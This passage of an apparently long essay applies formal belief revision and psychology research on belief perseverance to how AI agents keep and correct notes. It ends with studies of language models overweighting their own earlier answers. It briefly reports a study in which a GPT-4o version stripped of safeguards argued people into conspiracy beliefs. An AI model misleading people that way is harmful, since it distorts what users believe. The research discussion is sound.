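| Transitivity | If $p \le q$ and $q \le r$, then $p \le r$ | The ranking has no loops |
| Dominance | If $p \vdash q$, then $p \le q$ | A claim is never more entrenched than something it entails |
| Conjunctiveness | $p \le (p \wedge q)$ or $q \le (p \wedge q)$ | "$p$ and $q$" is at least as entrenched as the weaker of the two |
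| Minimality | If $K$ is consistent, $p \notin K$ exactly when $p \le q$ for all $q$ | Whatever the agent doesn't believe is at the bottom |
| Maximality | If $q \le p$ for all $q$, then $p$ is a logical truth | Only logical truths are at the top |

Dominance matters most for agents' notes. "Maria's sister lives in Paris" entails "Maria has a sister". Anyone who gives up the second claim must also give up the first, because the first would still imply the second. But they can give up the first and keep the second, since the sister may live in Rome.

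Dominance implies that "$p$ and $q$" can't be more entrenched than either part, and conjunctiveness implies that it can't be less entrenched than both, so it is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched part. The agent can also compare any two sentences, because conjunctiveness gives $p \le (p \wedge q)$ or $q \le (p \wedge q)$, dominance gives $(p \wedge q) \le q$ and $(p \wedge q) \le p$, and transitivity then gives $p \le q$ or $q \le p$.

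Once the agent has an ordering, one rule determines the whole contraction. Unless $p$ is a logical truth, which no agent can give up,

$$q \in K \div p \iff q \in K \text{ and } p < (p \vee q)$$

If $p$ turned out to be false, an agent that still believed "$p$ or $q$" could conclude $q$. So if "$p$ or $q$" is more entrenched than $p$, the agent has support for $q$ that doesn't depend on $p$, and it keeps $q$.

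### The guard and the missing TEA

Gemini's search for the TEA, which Google reports went on for many hours, makes a good small example. Suppose an operator gives the agent a list of the items in Pokémon Blue. Before opening the list, the agent has these beliefs:

- $d$: the guard is thirsty.
- $c$: the list is complete.
- $t$: the game contains the TEA.
- $t \wedge c \to l$: if the game contains the TEA and the list is complete, the TEA is on the list.

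It follows that the TEA is on the list, so the agent also believes $l$. The agent then opens the list and finds no TEA, so it has to revise by $\neg l$, which means contracting by $l$ first.

The rule needs a degree of entrenchment for every sentence, including ones nobody wrote down. In *Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents*, Lau, ter Hofstede and Bruza describe Mary-Anne Williams's method for deriving these degrees from a short ranked list of beliefs. A sentence's degree is the highest rank $j$ for which the beliefs ranked $j$ or above together prove it.

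Suppose the agent trusts the list more than its memory of the TEA, and ranks its beliefs from 4 (firmest) to 1. The agent needs $t$ to prove $l$, and $t$ has rank 1, so $l$ has degree 1. The agent keeps a belief $q$ only if "$l$ or $q$" has a degree above 1.

| Belief $q$ | Rank | Degree of "$l$ or $q$" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t \wedge c \to l$ | 4 | 4 | stays |
| $d$: the guard is thirsty | 3 | 3 | stays |
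| $c$: the list is complete | 2 | 2 | stays |
| $t$: the game contains the TEA | 1 | 1 | goes |
| $l$: the TEA is on the list | 1 (from the others) | 1 | goes |

The agent now adds $\neg l$. The list is complete and the TEA isn't on it, so the agent concludes that the game has no TEA. It may drop the search under Cohen and Levesque's rule, because it believes the goal is impossible. It still believes the guard is thirsty, so it has a good reason to look for another drink.

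If we swap the two lowest beliefs, $t$ has rank 2 and $c$ has rank 1. The sentence $l$ still has degree 1, because its proof depends on $c$. But "$l$ or $t$" now has degree 2 and "$l$ or $c$" has degree 1, so the agent keeps $t$ and gives up $c$. When it adds $\neg l$, it concludes that the list is incomplete. It therefore continues to search for the TEA, and it now has a reason to ignore the list next time.

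Both agents satisfied every postulate. They had the same beliefs and read the same list, and differed only in the order of two lines in a ranking.

If the new information had been the plain sentence "no TEA exists", and the agent had accepted it, the agent would have given up $t$ under either ranking, because the success postulate requires it. The second agent could keep its goal only because the evidence came from a source it could doubt. Most evidence an agent gets is like this. A test result, a log or an operator's message counts against a goal only when combined with a belief about the source, and the agent can give up that belief instead of the goal.

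A ranking can also cause the agent to lose beliefs unrelated to the conflict. Suppose the agent puts "the guard is thirsty" at the bottom, below $t$ and $c$. The sentence "$l$ or $d$" is then no more entrenched than $l$, so the rule removes $d$ as well. The agent correctly stops looking for the TEA but loses its best clue to what the guard wants. *SATEN*, by Williams and Sims, describes a belief revision program whose standard strategy behaves the same way. The strategy is fast, but it discards many beliefs unless the user's ranking states which ones are independent of each other. Another strategy works down from the top of the ranking and removes only beliefs that conflict with something at their own rank or above. It would keep the clue but requires more computation.

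Rott shows that dropping the less entrenched of two conflicting beliefs is sometimes wrong. Imagine someone who believes a shop is open and thinks, without much confidence, that the street is quiet. They are very sure that the street would be quiet if the shop were closed. They also believe, fairly firmly, that "the street is quiet and the shop is closed" is false, but only because they think the shop is open. If they learn that the shop is closed, they should keep the weak belief that the street is quiet and give up the firmer belief that the quoted statement is false. The contraction rule gives this result, but simply dropping the lowest-ranked belief does not.

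### Where a ranking should come from

Entrenchment can be useful. The second agent's ranking would have been better if the list had been a fan's unfinished draft and the agent had already seen the TEA in a shop. An agent that gave up every belief equally easily would reject arithmetic because of a typing error in a spreadsheet. Gärdenfors proposed that agents should hold on to beliefs with more explanatory power and informational value, so that a law of nature would usually outlast a single factual report. Williams and Sims give similar advice for databases, where system laws and integrity constraints should outrank contingent facts. An agent's assigned goal should be very hard to dislodge, and a guess from the project chat should be easy to dislodge.

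The theory offers little guidance on how to obtain these rankings. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists this gap among the obstacles to using AGM in practice. Williams and Sims leave the ranking to the user, and report that in most applications people could work one out naturally while designing the system.

Lau and colleagues built an entrenchment ranking automatically from repetition. Their agent filtered web pages for a user who marked pages as relevant or not. The more often a keyword appeared in the relevant pages and not in the others, the more entrenched the agent's belief that the user wanted it. In their example, with five relevant and five irrelevant pages, "business" appeared in all five relevant pages and got a rank of 0.856. "Commerce" appeared in four and got 0.836. "Insurance" appeared in only one, and its score of 0.401 was too low for the agent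 to form a belief.

This is a sensible use of repetition, because the user judged each page separately. Counting how often a goal appears in an agent's own notes would be much less informative, since many of the appearances may be copies.

### Testing notes against dominance

A goal that an agent repeats in its notes can naturally be called "entrenched". Dominance provides a test of whether it is entrenched in Gärdenfors and Makinson's sense.

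Let $G$ be "the TEA in this game will get us past the guard" and $T$ be "this game contains the TEA". $G$ entails $T$, so any rational ranking has $G \le T$. However confident the agent becomes in $G$, it must be at least as confident in $T$.

In a text store, the two lines have separate careers. The agent restates $G$ in its goal list and in every new summary, since summaries are supposed to contain goals and next steps. It may write $T$ once, early on, or never, because the point seems too obvious to record. Suppose it wrote $T$ once, ten summaries now contain $G$, and the agent deletes the line with $T$ after seeing the item list. The store now contains $G$ ten times and $T$ not at all. If the belief set is what the store contains, then by minimality the missing $T$ is at the bottom of the ranking, while $G$ is somewhere above it:

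$$T < G, \quad \text{but} \quad G \vdash T \;\Rightarrow\; G \le T$$

These can't both hold, so no entrenchment ordering describes this store.

A defender of the notes could reply that the belief set is what a reader would infer from the store, and that any reader who sees $G$ will infer $T$. On this reading, the store's ranking no longer violates dominance, but deleting the line didn't remove the belief. The agent attempted a contraction that failed the success postulate, since $T$ still follows from what is left.

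The theory also shows how many entries the agent has to edit to remove a belief. A kernel of a belief is a set of entries that together entail it, but no longer do if any one of them is taken out. To remove the belief, the agent has to take at least one entry out of every kernel. Each of the ten summaries entails $T$ by itself, so each is a kernel, and the agent has to edit all ten. In the sales report example, the summary, the log and the lesson each imply that the supplier has a cap, so the agent has to correct all three.

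Formal systems prevent such gaps by recalculating the ranking. SATEN, for example, converts its ranking into one that meets the conditions before it finishes a revision. In an example from Lau and colleagues, an agent believes at rank 0.785 that the user doesn't want pages about sculpture, and it has a rule that sculpture is a kind of art. When it learns at rank 0.856 that the user doesn't want pages about art, it automatically raises the belief about sculpture to 0.856, because the rule and the new belief together entail it. Adding a line to a notes file leaves the other lines unchanged. A model could make such adjustments during consolidation, but only if it traced what each note presupposes.

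Transitivity could fail too. Which of two conflicting notes wins may depend on how often each appears, how recent it is, and whether it is in a file that the agent loads every session. One note could beat a second because the agent has repeated it more, the second could beat a third because it is newer, and the third could beat the first because it is in the file that always loads. The three would then form a loop with no least entrenched note. Storing notes as text files doesn't prevent such a loop, but experiments would have to show whether agents behave this way.

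Some lines in a text store tend to survive and others tend to disappear, for reasons such as format, position and repetition. These tendencies can resemble an entrenchment ordering, and with careful upkeep they might amount to one, but they don't have to. The difference matters because an agent with only these tendencies can give up what a goal presupposes and still keep the goal, which a ranking that obeyed dominance would prevent.

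### Objections to the ideal

This test is useful only if the ideal behind it is sound, and AGM has had many critics. In 1992 Hans Rott questioned the requirement that a single ranking make every pair of beliefs comparable. As Almeida and Casals summarise the worry, transitivity and totality can misrepresent importance that depends on context. Being right about an item list may matter more when looking for a drink than when planning a battle, and there may be no answer to whether "the guard is thirsty" is more or less entrenched than "water attacks hurt fire types".

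One reply is that the ordering was never meant to be permanent. As Booth points out in *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, Gärdenfors originally defined it relative to a particular belief set, so it can change when the beliefs do. Another reply, which Rott himself developed, is to generalise entrenchment so that some beliefs are not comparable. The argument from dominance holds either way, because it compares only two sentences, one of which entails the other, and relies only on logic. Even an agent with a very incomplete ranking can't rationally give up "Maria has a sister" and keep "Maria's sister lives in Paris".

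The objection from logical closure is more serious. A belief set contains every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs, so it is infinite, and no real agent could store or check it. Exact AGM revision is also intractable in the worst case. The philosopher Isaac Levi replied that a belief set represents what an agent is committed to believing, which can be far more than it has thought of. His reply explains the idealisation but doesn't help anyone implement it.

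A more practical reply is to replace the belief set with a belief base, a finite list of sentences that the agent believes directly. The agent derives its other beliefs from these and drops them when they lose their support. A belief base is much more like a notes file, and it can show which beliefs depend on others, which a belief set hides. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the first and derives the second from his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still thinks Smith will vote for the subsidy, but Bob now thinks she won't.

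Before the news, Abe and Bob held the same beliefs about the party and Smith. They reacted differently because only Bob's belief about Smith depended on his belief about the party. When an agent writes down a conclusion without its reason, it turns a dependent belief like Bob's into an independent one like Abe's. "Build a queue" started as a consequence of the supplier's cap, and should have been dropped when the cap ended. Once the summary listed it as a separate line, it became a basic entry that could remain without the cap. Almeida and Casals make a related criticism of AGM, which has no way to mark whether a belief was derived or where it came from. Some older programs did store the justification for each belief.

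Critics also doubt the success postulate, because an agent shouldn't accept everything it is told. Several alternatives let the agent refuse. In semi-revision, the agent adds the new sentence to its base and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some of the old ones, whichever have less epistemic value. In David Makinson's screened revision, the agent rejects anything that conflicts with a set of core beliefs that no input can remove. An agent that reads emails from strangers needs something like this, but the ability to refuse removes the guarantee that a correction will work. Under AGM, the agent always accepts an operator's note that the supplier has no cap, whereas under semi-revision it keeps the note only if the note has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. The agent can therefore discard the note because of support those beliefs gained merely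 by being copied.

AGM also doesn't represent time explicitly, which matters for the sales report. Rens (2015), in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination*, distinguishes revision, where an agent learns something about a world that hasn't changed, from update, where the world itself has changed. There was never a TEA in Pokémon Blue, so an agent that learns this should revise and accept that it was wrong from the start. If the supplier did cap trial accounts, the cap was real until 10 March, and the agent should update. Its earlier logs would still be accurate for the trial period. An agent whose notes have lost their dates can't tell whether to revise or update.

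### More than one correction

An agent that runs for weeks will receive many corrections, but basic AGM covers only one. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) explains that AGM determines what the agent believes after a revision but not how the agent now ranks those beliefs, so the agent has no ordering to use for the next revision. *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) shows that the AGM postulates are therefore too weak and allow improper responses to a sequence of observations.

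Their answer was to revise the agent's whole epistemic state $E$, which includes its strategy for changing its mind as well as its beliefs $B(E)$. They added four postulates for an agent that learns first $\alpha$ and then $\beta$:

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If $\beta \vdash \alpha$, then $B(E*\alpha*\beta) = B(E*\beta)$ | If the second report includes the first, the first makes no difference |
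| C2 | If $\beta \vdash \neg\alpha$, then $B(E*\alpha*\beta) = B(E*\beta)$ | If the second report contradicts the first, the agent ends up as if it had heard only the second |
| C3 | If $\alpha \in B(E*\beta)$, then $\alpha \in B(E*\alpha*\beta)$ | If $\beta$ alone would lead the agent to believe $\alpha$, it still believes $\alpha$ after hearing both |
| C4 | If $\neg\alpha \notin B(E*\beta)$, then $\neg\alpha \notin B(E*\alpha*\beta)$ | Hearing $\alpha$ first can't be what makes the agent reject $\alpha$ later |

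These still allow many ways of revising the ordering. At one extreme is natural revision, which changes the ordering as little as possible. Suppose the sales report agent ranks three possibilities. The most plausible is that the company has a trial account and the engineer who mentioned it is reliable. The second is that the engineer is reliable but the company has since moved to a paid account. The third is that the engineer is unreliable, in which case trial and paid accounts are equally plausible. The operator now tells the agent that the account is paid. Under natural revision, the agent moves the second possibility to the top and leaves the rest in order. If it then learns that the engineer is unreliable, only the third possibility fits, so it stops believing that the account is paid.

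So the agent has lost a correct belief from the operator because it learned something bad about the engineer. Natural revision satisfies all four of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates, although Darwiche and Pearl criticised it. Booth and Meyer therefore add a requirement that the agent must not completely ignore the report before the latest one. Lexicographic revision, at the other extreme, moves every possibility with a paid account above every possibility with a trial account. This keeps the operator's correction, but gives the same priority to whatever the agent heard last, including a hasty guess. Booth and Meyer propose a compromise called restrained revision, which changes the ordering almost as little as natural revision does but uses the new report to break ties. This is enough to keep the correction here.

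C2 sets the most demanding standard for agents that keep notes. If an agent hears that there is a cap and then that there isn't, it should end up believing what it would have believed had nobody mentioned a cap. By 20 March the sales report agent does not come close to meeting this standard, since it has a queue, a log and a lesson that it would never have produced otherwise. It hasn't strictly broken C2, which applies to two reports in a row, because it read two weeks of its own notes between the reports and each time received the cap again as a new input. In all of these theories an input is a sentence that the agent receives, and the postulates don't distinguish a new report from an old belief that the agent wrote down and read back.

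## Belief perseverance in people

Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate requires that a contradicted report leave no trace on what an agent believes. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested people against a similar standard by giving them false evidence, retracting it, and measuring what they still believe. People usually keep some of the belief, an effect called belief perseverance. The experiments also help separate its possible causes, some of which don't depend on having a human mind.

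### Invented test scores

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked participants to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. Each participant then received a score unrelated to her answers. *Belief Perseverance*, a summary of the study by Changing Minds, gives the three possible scores as 10, 17 and 24 out of 25. Afterwards, in what psychologists call a debriefing, the experimenters explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and at random.

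Ross and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that the participants understood and accepted the debriefing. But the invented scores still strongly influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future.

Vanity is a poor explanation for this, because someone protecting her self-image would have welcomed the news that her low score meant nothing. In the second experiment, observers who watched the participants receive their scores and overheard the debriefing also held on to their first impressions of the participants' ability.

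In the terms of belief revision, this debriefing called only for contraction, since a random score is no evidence either way.

### Invented firefighters

The 1980 paper tested a belief that the participants had little personal stake in. In its first experiment, most of the 70 Stanford undergraduates read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw each man's answers to a risk-taking test. Half of these readers saw a successful firefighter who preferred risky options, and the other half saw one who preferred cautious options. Every reader wrote a page explaining the link between risk-taking and success. Two-thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had made up the evidence, had shown other people the opposite, and didn't know the true relationship.

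All the participants then estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. A control group that had read nothing about who succeeded gave an estimate 25.5 percentage points higher for successful firefighters than for unsuccessful ones. Debriefed readers of the risk-taking success story put successful firefighters 36.0 points higher, and debriefed readers of the cautious success story put them 1.3 points lower. The two debriefed groups still differed by about 37 points, although neither had any evidence left. Among readers who had no debriefing, the gap was 66 points.

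Anderson and colleagues describe the theories as surviving "virtually intact" because the reduction was not statistically significant. This seems too strong, because the debriefing removed more than two-fifths of the gap on this measure, and groups of 10 to 20 people are too small to show that it had no effect. Still, much of the belief survived, even though it had rested on only two cases.

In the second experiment, with 60 students, only some of the participants wrote an explanation. The table gives the gap between the average answers of people who saw a positive link and people who saw a negative one, calculated from the paper's group averages:

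| Measure | No debriefing, no explanation | Debriefing after writing an explanation | Debriefing, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated difference in risky choices (points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| Predictions for four new trainees (largest possible gap 8) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Estimates for five new test questions (points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |

After the debriefing, 67% to 84% of the original gap remained among people who had written an explanation, depending on the measure, compared with 15% to 48% among those who hadn't. The effect of explaining was significant on the three measures combined, though not on the first alone. No group wrote an explanation and then skipped the debriefing, so writing might have made the belief stronger to begin with instead of protecting it from the debriefing.

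The kind of explanation people write also seems to affect perseverance. In the first experiment, some participants wrote a general account, such as that a brave firefighter would save people from a burning building while a timid one would stand by. Others only restated that the successful candidate had picked more of the risky answers. Writing a general account was associated with more perseverance, while restating the cases did not seem to increase it. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

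Some of this perseverance may be reasonable. Two made-up cases could lead someone to think of a real reason why firefighters need courage, and that reason is no worse when the cases turn out to be fictional. Anderson and colleagues accept this for any individual, but they point out that the same procedure led people to opposite conclusions with equal ease, and both can't be right. One participant who had seen the positive cases warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

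### The warehouse fire

In a second line of experiments, participants read a series of short news reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentions a short circuit near a closet, and another says the closet held oil paint and gas cylinders. Later, the police say the closet was actually empty. The participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions, or why the fire was so intense.

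Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave versions of this story to 81 students. The table shows how many of each participant's answers, on average, fitted each explanation, along with how often participants mentioned the paint and gas as though nobody had corrected the report:

| What the reports contained | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
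|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The same correction, plus signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, no paint or gas | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The plain correction made almost no difference, although 95.2% of the people who received it could recall it. When the reports also offered another cause, petrol-soaked rags found in suspicious circumstances, the influence of the paint and gas fell most of the way to the level of people who had never read about them. Only 75% of this group recalled the correction, so remembering a correction is different from reasoning in line with it. Even so, this group still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as the others did.

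In another experiment in the same paper, with 61 students, one group read that the paint and gas were in a shop across the street. They remembered this well but rarely used it to explain the fire, averaging 1.13 such answers against 3.40 for people who had read about the closet and then the correction. This suggests that people rely on an idea when it helps explain what happened in the story, not merely because they remember it. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1% of all the participants blamed the paint and gas. People can answer a direct question correctly and still rely on the wrong cause when they explain the smoke or the explosions.

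In 1994 Johnson and Seifert published a fuller account of these experiments and named the continued influence effect. Many later studies borrowed the design, but close replications are rare. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated one of the 1994 experiments online with 44 French speakers. Participants divided 60 points among possible answers. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave an average of 21.7 points to answers based on the false report. Those who had read neither gave 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would produce. The standardised effect size, *d*, was 0.69, less than half the original 1.52, and with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 1.29.

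An earlier attempt, by Connor Desai and Reimers in 2019, was harder to interpret. Their control group also read a correction that mentioned the paint and gas, and the two groups referred to these equally often. Laurent and colleagues argue that this could mean the correction had worked completely. They also cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One found that corrections moderately reduce belief in false information, and the other that the remaining influence is generally small and varies with circumstances. The effect appears to be real but weaker than the early experiments suggested.

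### Why beliefs outlive their evidence

Anderson and colleagues favour self-generated explanations as the cause of belief perseverance. People construct an explanation to fit the evidence, but the explanation then no longer depends on that evidence. Someone who has worked out why risk-takers make good firefighters still has the argument after the two cases have been discredited. Anderson and New's *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance* proposes that belief depends on how easily causal arguments for each side come to mind. The philosopher Gilbert Harman drew the related lesson that people generally don't keep track of the reasons for their beliefs.

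Selective recall is another possible explanation. A student who hears that she scored 24 out of 25 might remember friends who confide in her. These memories are genuine, and a debriefing about the score doesn't discredit them. If she had heard that she scored 10, she might have remembered times she misjudged people instead. The false score would then have influenced which true evidence she thought of. This explanation fits the suicide-note results well, but they don't directly show what the participants remembered.

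People can also recall a false claim without the label that marks it as false, or confuse its source with the source of the correction, according to the review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* adds that people can remember a claim but not its source. Repetition makes this worse, because a familiar claim comes to mind easily even when its source doesn't.

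The third explanation is that people lack an alternative. If the closet was empty, nothing else in the story explains the explosions, so a reader who wants the story to make sense has only the paint and gas to work with. The arson result supports this directly, because adding a cause reduced reliance on the old one when correction alone did not. The lack of an alternative would also help explain why studies of retracted claims about a person's character give mixed results. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that such claims may persist only when they fit what else people know about the person, but many experiments use lists of unconnected behaviours.

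One experiment shows that people use a false report to reach new conclusions even after they learn that it was wrong. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, varied when 64 students read the correction to the fire story. Some read it straight after the false report, and others six reports later. Both groups relied on the paint and gas to the same extent. If they had done so only because they failed to revise earlier conclusions, the early correction should have worked much better, since it left little time to draw any.

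These accounts are compatible, and probably more than one applies. The firefighter experiments are the best evidence that a written explanation matters, and the warehouse fire study is the best evidence that the lack of an alternative explanation matters.

### What removes a false belief

Plain retraction is the weakest remedy, but it is better than nothing, and there is little reason to withhold a correction for fear that it will strengthen the false belief. Researchers once worried about this "backfire effect", but Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed the research in 2020 and found widespread failures to replicate it, even under conditions that should have favoured it. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers who first proposed the effect, wrote in 2021 that false beliefs probably persist for other reasons.

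Debriefing works better when it also explains perseverance itself. In the 1975 study, researchers told some participants that their scores were random and explained how a first impression can outlast its evidence. This "process" debriefing generally removed participants' false beliefs about their own ability. A warning given in advance is less effective. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that telling people about the continued influence effect beforehand reduced it without removing it.

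Specifying which claim is false also helps. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed people a video of a theft and then included false details in their questions, such as that a woman's grey jacket was red. About a week after a typical debriefing, some participants still endorsed the false details. In a second study, with 439 people, a longer debriefing explained how memory errors occur. When it also named and described the false details, the effect of the misinformation disappeared.

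Siebert and Siebert (2021) distinguish awareness training, which teaches people about belief perseverance in general, from counter-speech, which refutes a specific claim. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, Siebert and Siebert (2024) report an experiment with 876 people in which both methods reduced perseverance and the combination reduced it more than either alone. These effects are averages, and many people do update properly, since only 364 of the participants showed perseverance in the first place.

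Anderson and colleagues also suggested having people consider the opposite, either by explaining after the debriefing why the reverse relationship might hold or by listing reasons for both possibilities before seeing any evidence. Anderson returned to both methods in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*. The methods follow from the theory that arguments sustain a belief, because they give people arguments for the opposite belief too. They may suit cases where nobody knows the truth, as with the firefighters. When someone knows the real cause, it is simpler to supply it, as the arson reports did.

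In the first study of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,092 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had lost almost all of its safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The participants then learned that the model had misled them, and in a second conversation another instance of it rebutted its false claims one by one. After this debriefing, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a second study, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, the debriefing cut belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level.

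The debriefing here had a different task from those in 1975 and 1980, which may be why the results look opposite. The firefighter debriefing could only take evidence away, because nobody knew the true relationship. In the conspiracy study, a fact-checking model rated 91% of the participants' theories false, so the second conversation could offer real evidence against them. In belief revision terms, the participants had grounds to revise their beliefs and not only to contract them, so it was reasonable for them to finish with less belief than they began with. Costello and colleagues gave everyone the admission of deception and the rebuttal together, so their result can't show how much each contributed.

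Good debriefings can have lasting effects. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led people to believe in events that had never happened to them. The share who believed fell from 52% to 6.8% after a debriefing and was 8% three days later. *Debriefing works* tested people a week after a detailed debriefing about fake news stories. Many still had a memory of a story but no longer believed it. People can evidently stop believing a claim while still remembering it, so correcting them doesn't require making them forget.

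### What could carry over to an agent's notes

Some of the human effects involve feelings. Miketta found that people who had received false feedback threatening their self-image felt its after-effects for a day or longer, despite a debriefing. Sherman and Kim (2002), in *Affective Perseverance*, taught people pleasant or unpleasant meanings for Chinese characters, and people still liked or disliked the characters after learning that the meanings were wrong. These effects need not carry over to an agent's notes, because storing text in a file involves no self-esteem to protect or embarrassment to avoid. A model trained on human writing might still write defensively, but only tests on models can show whether it does.

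False beliefs also persist when self-esteem is not at stake. The observers in the 1975 study were judging someone else, and few students have a personal stake in the psychology of firefighters. The features these experiments share could all exist in text.

The most obvious parallel with agents is that an explanation can outlive its evidence. In people this is a claim about memory, but an agent can literally lose the evidence, since it can write an explanation to a file and then lose the observations behind it at the next compaction. The firefighter study also found that giving a general explanation was associated with more perseverance, while restatements were harmless. This is worrying for agents because consolidation aims to draw general principles from a few cases. A log line saying that the import stalled on 3 March resembles a restatement, whereas a lesson that this supplier can't handle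 fast requests resembles a general explanation.

As in people, a false claim could persist in an agent when the correction offers no other explanation. If the operator of the sales report agent writes only "there is no cap", the notes still record errors that the cap used to explain, and an agent that looks for a cause will find the old one. If the operator writes that the cap applied to the trial account, which ended on 10 March, the errors have an explanation and the queue no longer has a purpose. The correction could also become separated from the false claim, as it does in human memory, if the two are in different files and the agent retrieves only one.

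Agents have advantages over the people in these experiments. Johnson and Seifert told their participants not to turn back to earlier reports, but an agent can reread its sources if it has kept them. An operator can also delete a false entry, which nobody can do to a person's memory. Greenspan and Loftus note, for example, that jurors remain influenced by evidence a judge has told them to disregard. But deleting the line about the cap would leave the lesson drawn from it, and the firefighter experiments suggest that the lesson will last.

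## How language models treat their own earlier statements

An agent's notes could preserve a false belief much as human memory does, depending partly on how the model treats them. The argument that a false goal can gain support without new evidence assumes that language models favour their own earlier statements. Researchers have tested this assumption within a single context, mostly by letting a model answer a question and then giving it a reason to reconsider. Models keep some earlier answers when they should change them and abandon others they should have kept, and much seems to depend on how the challenge is presented.

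### Hiding a model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models two-choice questions, such as whether the town of Ban Pa Sak lies at latitude 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt then gave advice attributed to another model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers made up the adviser, so they could make it agree with the first answer, disagree or give no answer. The model could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and "xx" replaced it in the other half.

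Researchers could not run this experiment on people, because people remember what they have just said. A model remembers its answer only as text in its context, so deleting the text deletes the memory. Compaction removes much of an agent's earlier reasoning in the same way.

The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. Averaged over all the kinds of advice, it changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden from it and in 13.1% when the answer was visible. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer in 85.0% of cases with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible.

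Part of this gap comes from random sampling rather than stubbornness, since a model that can't see its first answer will sometimes give a different one by chance. The model's confidence, which the researchers measured from the probability it gave to each option, is better evidence. When the model received no advice and couldn't see its first answer, it was almost perfectly calibrated. When it could see the answer, still with no advice, it was overconfident by 21 percentage points on average, although its own answer was the only information added. The same double counting could happen on a larger scale in an agent's notes.

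Kumaran and colleagues tested some other explanations, including that the model was copying its first answer without rereading the question. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. This suggests it wasn't simply copying, though it still kept an obvious mistake about a quarter of the time.

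Another possible explanation is that models rely more on text in their context than on knowledge stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model needed no stored knowledge. The effect was about as large as before.

The third check tested whether it mattered whose answer the model saw. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, the effect disappeared: the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it wasn't. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. That may be right, but the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, so the change in attribution may not be the only reason the effect disappeared.

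### Too much weight on criticism

The same model also overreacted to disagreement. Bayes' rule gives the confidence it should have had in its first choice, B, after an adviser chose A:

$$P(B \mid \text{advice } A) = \frac{P(\text{advice } A \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(\text{advice } A)}$$

Suppose the model is 80% sure of B and the adviser is right 70% of the time. The new confidence should be

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63.$$

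When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. In this example, its confidence would fall from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to A. Agreeing advice moved its confidence about 1.1 times as far as the rule allows. An adviser with 50% accuracy provides no information, yet the model switched more often than not unless it started out at least 77% confident.

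When Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer, the two errors partly offset each other. The visible answer raised its confidence and the criticism lowered it too far, so the model ended up only slightly overconfident after opposing advice. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, the criticism had a much stronger effect than the visible answer. The model switched answers in 83.8% of cases when it could see its first answer and 87.9% when it couldn't. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, behaved more like Gemma, with corresponding rates of 36.2% and 81.8%.

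These results support the premise that models favour their own earlier statements, but only for statements that nobody challenges. A model that rereads its own claim may become more confident in it for no good reason, but a plain contradiction will often make it give up the claim, sometimes wrongly.

### Whether authorship matters

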